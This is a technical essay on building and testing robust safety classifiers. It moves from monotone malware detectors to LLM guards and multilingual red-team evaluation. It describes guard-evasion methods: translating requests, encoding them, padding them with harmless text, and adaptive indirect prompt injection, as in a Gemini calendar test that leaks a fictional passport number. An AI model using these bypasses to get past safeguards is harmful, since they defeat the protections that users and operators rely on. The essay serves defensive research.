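$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

In other words, no available change can get a flagged program past the detector.

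Designers can build such a defense by using only features that the attacker can't easily modify, and any classifier will then work. Gimenez and colleagues consider this unworkable for detectors that examine a program without running it, because an attacker can change almost any feature by adding useless material.

The alternative is to use a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when features increase, with features that the attacker can only increase. If $P \preceq P'$, then every feature of $P'$ is at least as large as the same feature of $P$, so $P'$ scores at least as high as $P$.

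Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, looked for features that are easy to increase but hard to decrease. An attacker can easily make a program open more files, but removing a file operation may break the malware, so "opens at least 32 files" is a suitable feature. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the feature has to be the absence of a signature. The proportion of a file made up of a particular byte is unsuitable, because an attacker can lower it by adding other bytes.

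### Why every robust classifier is monotone in disguise

Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that anyone can rewrite a robust classifier as a monotone one by choosing the right features. A simple choice is the classifier's own verdict, with 1 for "flag" and 0 for "allow". By the definition of robustness, no available change can turn a 1 into a 0, so the attacker can only increase this feature. The rule "flag the program if the feature is 1" is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original classifier. Their proof uses the classifier's score instead of its verdict, which requires the slightly stronger assumption that no available change lowers the score at all.

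This result rules out a robust detector that works on an entirely different principle. It doesn't help anyone build a robust detector, because finding the right feature is as hard as building the robust classifier.

Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone and ordinary versions of the same type of classifier on two feature sets: a standard set of several thousand features, and a set of 40 that they chose because those features are hard to reduce. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught.

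| Features | Classifier | AUC | Programs still caught after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

A monotone classifier did not help with the standard features, because the attacks could lower some of them. The chosen features alone provided nearly all the robustness. Raising robustness from 99% to a guaranteed 100% lowered AUC by 16 points, which would be a poor tradeoff if attackers used only these eight attacks.

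### Adding scores and taking the highest

Suppose a detector gives a piece of malicious evidence a score of +3 and each harmless-looking feature a score of −0.5, and flags any program whose total is at least 1. An attacker who adds five harmless-looking features brings the total down to

$$3 - 5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

and the program gets through. If the detector used the highest score instead of the sum, the result would still be 3 after five additions or five thousand.

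A sum is also monotone if no feature can have a negative score. Giving harmless features a score of 0 would keep the total at 3. A maximum, however, ignores evidence that accumulates. Three clues worth 0.6 each add up to 1.8, which is above the threshold, but their maximum is only 0.6.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android malware detector built around this idea. MalSets turns each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a list of 200 numbers. It takes the highest value at each position across all the features, then adds these values into a score using weights that can't be negative. Taking the maximum prevents harmless features from cancelling malicious evidence, and the non-negative weights prevent a larger value from lowering the score.

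MalSets needs both the maximum and the restricted weights. An otherwise identical model with unrestricted weights learned to treat some high values as signs of a harmless app. The strongest attack, which added pieces of code from harmless apps, hid about 96.5% of the malware that this model had previously caught. None of the five attacks got malware past MalSets, even when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

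### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A monotone classifier can't treat anything as evidence that a program is safe. If a malicious app differs from a harmless one only in lacking some reassuring feature, the harmless app will get at least as high a maliciousness score. Herzog and colleagues compared four pairs of detectors on 30 months of apps from Google's store, without an attacker.

| Detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Relative loss |
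|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets and its twin | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |
| Drebin | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |

The loss depends heavily on the design, and MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary version of DeepDrebin. MalSets outperforms its own non-monotone twin only under attack, and its F1 score is about ten points lower when nobody attacks. When an attacker modified every malicious app and the detectors retrained each month on 400 newly labelled apps, MalSets stayed at 38.4%, while the twin fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how far the attacker went.

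Incer and colleagues had measured a similar drop in detection on 1.1 million Windows programs. They trained detectors on earlier scans and tested them on later ones, at a false positive rate of about 1%. An ordinary classifier caught 74.6% of malware, and the monotone one caught 61.9%. Some of this gap came from discarding features, since the monotone classifier used only eight of the original 13 feature categories.

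They recovered most of it by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one did. One pair caught 73% of malware with about 1% false positives. The monotone classifier caught 56%, and an attacker couldn't get that malware past it with the changes that Incer and colleagues had considered. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so an attacker could still disguise that malware to evade detection.

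Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 and ran monotone classifiers alongside ordinary ones in its antivirus product. The monotone classifiers caught less malware overall but caught some that the ordinary ones missed. One of them blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Such classifiers resist attacks like the one on Cylance. However, Microsoft feeds their scores into another model that makes the final decision, and the guarantee extends to that decision only if that model is also monotone.

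### Changes outside the guarantee

A proof about monotone classifiers holds only if it correctly lists what attackers can do. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors couldn't get a trusted signature. Microsoft describes attackers who obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, although Incer and colleagues had limited their list of trusted signers to well-known ones, which are harder to impersonate.

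Attacks that delete or move content are a more general problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, studied classifiers for malicious PDF files, which have a tree structure. They verified that monotone classifiers would still detect about 99% of malicious files after any insertion. The verified figure was 6–9% if an attacker could delete any one branch, and zero if the attacker could delete any two.

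Those last figures are pessimistic, because deleting a branch may remove the malicious code and leave a harmless file. But Chen and colleagues also built an attack that moved the malicious code elsewhere in the file and deleted other material, and checked that the result still behaved maliciously. It eventually got every test file past a monotone classifier, with at most about ten feature changes per file. A classifier they had trained to withstand both insertions and deletions still caught 44% of files after three weeks of a similar attack.

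When an attacker can swap one feature for another, designers can sometimes merge the two. Windows has two nearly equivalent commands for creating a file, and a malware author can replace one with the other. This lowers the count of the first command but not the combined count of both. Gimenez and colleagues trained a detector to find such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached an AUC of 93.0% and withstood 96% of attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to withstand substitutions missing from its examples.

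### A design for language models

Carrying this approach over to language models is a design argument, not an experimental result. A conditional defense uses an attribute to select one check, $c_{a(x)}$. An operator could instead run every check and act on the most severe verdict:

$$D(x) = \max_v c_v(x)$$

Each check might return 0 to allow a request, 1 to send it to a weaker model and 2 to block it. The maximum across all the checks can't be lower than the result of whichever check the attribute would have selected, so the attacker gains nothing by misleading the detector. In the earlier example of an English message whose harmful words are in Zulu, the Zulu check would run even if the detector labelled the message "English".

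Adding up the checks' results would weaken this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proves that a weighted sum of checks always gives the same result as "refuse if any check objects" only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. If a check has a weight of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.5, an objection from that check alone won't cause a refusal.

The same problem arises within a single check that averages its score over a long text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that adding harmless sentences to a harmful request raised the attack success rate against such a check from 2.5% to 90%. Giving more weight to the most harmful parts stopped this without increasing false positives, but in that test, adjusting the averaging check's threshold was also enough.

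Training a guard to look for the most harmful part of its input doesn't make it monotone. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, trained a guard to score content no lower than its most harmful part. This cut one attack's success rate from 75% to about 1%, but a search guided by the guard's scores still beat it on 47 of 50 items. The non-negative weights in MalSets guarantee the desired behaviour, while training only made it common.

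Running every check doesn't help if none of them can interpret the request. The design therefore needs a second rule that gives the strictest treatment to anything the system doesn't recognise. The rule has to apply to each passage separately, or an attacker could hide a few unrecognisable words in a page of ordinary English. It also requires the system to detect text it can't interpret, which is difficult because most classifiers return a score for any text, including text in languages they weren't trained on.

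Nothing written in a message could then make the system more lenient. Permission to do sensitive work would have to come from evidence that is hard to fake, such as a verified identity.

### False positives under the strictest rule

If any check can block a request, their false positives accumulate. Suppose that ten checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs and make their mistakes independently. The share of harmless inputs that at least one of them flags is

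$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

To keep the total at 1%, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.1%, which would require a higher threshold that lets more harmful requests through. The total is lower when the checks make mistakes on the same inputs, and it would stay at 1% if all ten always wrongly flagged the same ones.

Real safeguards fall between these extremes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven on 100 harmless prompts chosen to match a set of harmful ones. With only one safeguard in place, the system failed to answer 8% to 39% of the prompts, depending on the safeguard. At least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60% of the prompts. If the safeguards' mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 81%. Ordinary requests would probably lead to far fewer refusals, since most don't resemble harmful ones.

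An attacker can also cause false positives deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes subtly altered images that make guards reject harmless requests from people who unknowingly use the images. If any single check can block a request, the attacker has to fool only one.

The strict default for unrecognised input would mainly burden people who write in languages the checks don't cover. Sending their requests to a weaker model or a slower, more capable guard, instead of refusing them, would make each mistake less harmful but would not reduce the number of mistakes.

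### Where the comparison with malware fails

Malware authors mostly add features to a program, because removing existing ones might stop it from working. But a person writing to a language model can replace every word of a request without changing its meaning, for example by translating it. A classifier that is monotone in the words of a message therefore gives no protection against translation, which removes the incriminating words. Merging interchangeable features, such as a word and its translations, would help in principle, but for text this requires recognising the same meaning in any language or cipher, which is the unsolved problem of invariance. Running every check prevents the attacker from choosing which one applies, but it doesn't make any of them better at recognising a disguised request.

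A program that steals passwords is malicious however many harmless functions surround it, but extra words can make an alarming sentence harmless. For example, someone may quote a threat they have received and ask how to report it to the police. A monotone guard can't count added words as evidence of innocence, so if it flags the threat alone, it must also flag the request for help. It will get many such cases wrong, so the loss of accuracy could be larger for conversation than for malware.

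The approach works best for content that almost no context would make acceptable, such as complete instructions for producing a nerve agent. An operator could use a monotone check for a short list of such content and ordinary classifiers for everything else, and block a request if either flags it, as Incer and colleagues did with malware. Anthropic similarly accepts extra false positives in a few dangerous subjects as part of its safety margin for Fable 5. The monotone check would still miss instructions in a form it couldn't recognize, but an attacker couldn't hide recognizable instructions by surrounding them with a story, a job title or pages of harmless text.

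## How should such a defense be tested?

A tester starts by listing the attributes that could change the guard's verdict. Some are visible in the design, for example in routing rules, stricter thresholds for certain accounts and lists of supported languages. The guard may have learned to depend on others, and to find these the tester has to guess what the guard's training data lacked, such as dialects, unusual scripts or spoken requests. Attackers can also change several attributes at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, suggests testing combinations of at least language, cultural context, and fluency or expertise. Ten languages, five encodings and three modalities already make 150 combinations.

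### Building matched requests

For each attribute, the tester needs one set of requests in a reference form, usually typed English, and the same set in every other form. The set should include harmful requests and similar harmless ones. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, built such a collection by translating seven English test sets into 11 languages.

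A translated test set can fail to match the English original. Translation models sometimes refuse to translate a request that looks harmful, and a tester who drops those requests may end up with a milder set in the new language. Al Sahili and colleagues retranslated the failures from the English and recorded the few that still failed. They also used a language detector, which found that 1.2% of the translations were still in English even though they had passed every format check.

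Whether a translation keeps the meaning is harder to check. A language model compared each translation with its original and rated 99.6% as keeping the meaning. But when the same model labelled each safety prompt separately as harmful or harmless, the two versions got the same label only 92.6% of the time. Much of that mismatch is probably due to the model's labelling errors, since it disagreed with the original labels on 11.3% of the English prompts. A bilingual person should therefore read at least the pairs on which the guard's verdict changed, because translation errors are likely to be more common there.

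The judge that scores the answers needs checking in each language too. In *IndicSafeEval*, the attack success rates from a language model judge and from human judges differed by 5 points in Hindi and 8 in Bengali. If attack success rates in two languages differ by about that much, the difference could come entirely from the judge.

The tester must also confirm that the protected model still understands the requests, for example by sending harmless requests in the same form and checking the answers. Al Sahili and colleagues gave two small models the same maths problems in every language, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 44% in English to 24% in Arabic. Such a drop suggests that the model may be less capable in Arabic, but it doesn't prove that the model can't read the requests, because maths demands more than understanding a simple question.

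### The share that a change of form lets through

Let $R$ be the set of harmful requests that the guard blocks in the reference form. For another form $v$, the measure is

$$b_v = \frac{\text{number of requests in } R \text{ that pass in form } v}{\text{number of requests in } R}$$

Migone's bypass rate for 79 languages has the same structure. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) uses it for guards that approve AI agents' actions.

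Suppose a guard blocks 180 of 200 harmful requests in English, and 54 of those 180 pass when translated into Zulu. Then $b_v$ is 54/180, or 30%. Some of the 54 might have passed after any change of wording, so the tester also rewords the 180 requests in English. If 9 of the reworded requests pass, rewording alone accounts for about 5 of the 30 percentage points, and the change of language probably accounts for the other 25. If the model gives a usable harmful answer to 36 of the 54 requests that passed in Zulu, the attack works on 20% of the 180.

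Testers should count the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put harmful requests into images as plainly written words and sent them to the same model behind two different guards. With a guard that reads images, the system refused 100 of 100 requests, and the guard itself blocked 99 of them. With a guard that reads only text, the system refused 91 of 100, and all 91 refusals came from the model. The totals alone would make the guards look similar, even though the text guard blocked nothing. The text guard also let through every harmless request sent as an image, because it never received the images.

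The same researchers found that some tests of guards against encoded text give the guard the original plain request, which no deployed guard has, instead of the encoded request an attacker would send. A guard blocked 98% of requests when tested this way, but 28 to 30% when it received the encoded versions. Published testing code from other groups had the same flaw.

Each form should also get the same number of attempts, because repetition alone raises the chance of a success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 90 would succeed about 60% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, 100 times each. One scorer counted at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the outputs were incoherent or off-topic. A tester who tried English once and Zulu a hundred times could mistake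 the effect of repetition for an effect of language.

### Why the worst form matters, and why it looks worse than it is

An attacker will look for the form with the highest $b_v$, so the highest value is a better measure of security than the average. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models in English with their scores over four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both, and the other twelve lost 0.03 on average. But one of those twelve, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 0.65 to 0.53. English prompts make up a quarter of the four-language set, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49, and its score in the worst of them may have been lower.

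The highest observed value is also the one most inflated by luck. Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts in each of 79 languages, and the true rate is 30% in every one. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 6.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Across 79 languages, chance alone will typically put the highest rate near 46% and the lowest near 15%. The worst language would then seem three times as dangerous as the best, even though all are equally dangerous.

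Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) expresses it for two estimates $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ of true values $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$E[\max(\hat\mu_1, \hat\mu_2)] \ge \max(\mu_1, \mu_2)$$

Each estimate may be right on average, but choosing the highest favours estimates that chance has pushed up. Larger samples reduce this bias. With 500 prompts per language, the highest rate in the example would be near 35%.

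The remedy is to retest the worst cases on new prompts. In the example, the language that scored 46% would score about 30% the second time, give or take sampling error. If it instead scored 45% on 400 new prompts, the weakness would be real. The prompts have to be new because reusing the old ones would repeat any fluke in how they were chosen or translated.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) faces the same problem when it searches 1,089 locations in a language model for the one that best represents a person's identity. It chooses the location using half of the data and scores it on the other half. It also shuffles the labels many times and records the highest score from each shuffle, which shows how high a score chance alone can produce. A tester could shuffle the language labels in the same way.

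Retesting doesn't correct for forms that nobody tried. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the true worst case may be a language they leave out. Testers should also keep some forms secret from the guard's designers, since a normalizer can score perfectly on the encodings its designers anticipated and fail on others.

### Attacks that take account of the defense

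Matched requests test a guard against forms chosen in advance, but a real attacker can study the guard and adjust. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), a study of image classifiers, argues that a defense is trustworthy only if testers have tried it against an optimal attacker. Testers can't be sure they have found the optimal attack, but Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini show how much a serious attempt can change the results.

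In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, May 2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 as an assistant that reads calendar entries. An attacker had hidden instructions in one entry, and the attack succeeded if Gemini used a function to send out the user's (fictional) passport number. The researchers searched for effective instructions with three automated methods and measured the results on conversations that the search had not used. Without a defense, the best instruction from each method succeeded at least 96.8% of the time.

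They then added eight defenses, one at a time. The table gives the success rate of the most effective method, first with instructions developed against the undefended model, then with instructions developed against the defense itself.

| Defense | Original attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model examples of injections | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Mark outside text as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.4% |
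| Reword outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warn the model, after the outside text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Block improbable-looking text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Ask the same model to look for an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the outside text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attack raised the highest success rate against six of the eight defenses. It lowered the rate against the other two, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the search got poor feedback from the defended model even though the model remained vulnerable. An attacker can still use the original instructions, so the higher figure in each row is the right measure of a defense. By that standard, only the warning and the last classifier held up. That classifier never receives the outside text, so an attacker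 can't give it instructions directly.

The warning would interfere with users who want the assistant to share private data with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also expect that the warning and the classifiers suit this simple attack, which needs only one extra action, but may do worse against attacks that need more.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers searched again, this time against Gemini 2.5, the best injection for the calendar test succeeded 94.6% of the time. They write that without this second search they would have overestimated the model's robustness. In a similar test with email, which the training data had covered, the training lowered the highest success rate from 99.8% to 53.6%.

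Adding the warning to the trained model cut the calendar figure from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. Shi and colleagues conclude that training is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers need defenses at every level of the system. The results support combining defenses, but most of the protection in this test came from the warning, and a better underlying model could explain part of the difference between 10.8% and 6.2%.

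Azizi and colleagues reported a more extreme case in October 2026. A guardrail defense had no failures against their original attack, but once they adapted the attack, the defense failed 100% of the time under at least one security policy on four of five models.

A low success rate for adaptive attacks is weak evidence that a defense works unless the tester reports how much effort went into searching for them. Anthropic, for example, reported the number of queries and hours that went into its classifier tests.

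### False positives and the people who get them

A guard that blocks everything would get a perfect score on every test so far. In one test by Azizi and colleagues, a small Qwen model used as a guard missed only 0.7% of prompt injections but also blocked every harmless message. To compare defenses fairly, they made the undefended guard stricter until it blocked as many harmless actions as the defended one, then compared how many attacks each let through. In 72 such comparisons, four defenses did better than this baseline in 45, tied in 21 and did worse in 6.

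Testers should also measure false positives with matched requests. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% of the same prompts in the other 11 languages, with the highest rate in Bengali. Its refusal rate for unsafe prompts hardly changed in most languages. Llama-3.1-8B had a different problem, refusing 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. A single safety score would not show this difference between the two models.

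Models that strongly resist attacks can also refuse many harmless requests, which attack tests don't measure. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B had a low attack success rate on one of the tests while refusing fewer harmless requests, so developers can avoid at least some of these refusals.

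Similar gaps appear between dialects of English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compares safety filters for image generators across five dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 points more often than in standard American English. *How AI Fails* (2025) examines a model that scores text for toxicity and finds a higher false positive rate for African American English at nearly every threshold, so an operator can't remove the gap by moving the threshold.

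Comparisons between groups need matched items, because people in different groups may write about different things. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of GLM's 13 mistakes involved slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and the test had no equivalent items for most other groups. When sentences differed only in the group named, the error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for sentences about Black people, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8.

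Developers should report both figures. The matched figure better shows whether the model reacts to the identity itself, but it leaves out people who are blocked because their ordinary speech includes a reclaimed word.

There is little public evidence on how false positive rates vary by profession. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measures unnecessary refusals for prompts that mention different social identities, but that isn't the same as testing the requests that nurses, toxicologists or security engineers send at work. Developers could collect harmless requests from people in these jobs and report the false positive rate for each job. They should also convert each rate into interruptions per person. If a guard wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests, a typical user who sends 20 a day has one wrongly blocked every 100 days on average. If it wrongly blocks 5% of a toxicologist's requests,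 a toxicologist who sends 20 a day has one blocked every day on average.

Attackers can switch to a different form of input when the guard is strict about one. A Bengali speaker with a medical question usually can't switch to English, or doesn't know that it would help. A guard that is strict about only some forms therefore mostly burdens people who aren't trying to get around it.

### What a developer should publish

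The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method of attack and disagreement among judges, instead of a single score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is often unclear whether a failure outside English comes from the model or from the classifiers around it. For outsiders to judge a defense that depends on an attribute, they would need at least:

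- the list of forms tested, with the number of requests in each and the share that the model understood;
- the share of blocked requests that passes in each form, with uncertainty ranges, and the retest results for the worst forms;
- the false positive rate on matched harmless requests, by language, dialect and profession;
- the number of blocks by the guard and refusals by the model, counted separately;
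- how much the attackers knew about the defense, how long they searched, and which forms the designers had not seen.

Some of this information would help attackers, who could look up the weakest language in a table. The Forum advises keeping high-risk test items private while publishing methods and aggregate results, but an average over languages hides the weakness. A developer could publish the worst rate immediately without naming the language, give the full table to an outside auditor, and release the names after fixing the problem. False positive rates don't need to be delayed, because they show where the guard is too strict, and the people affected could cite them in complaints.
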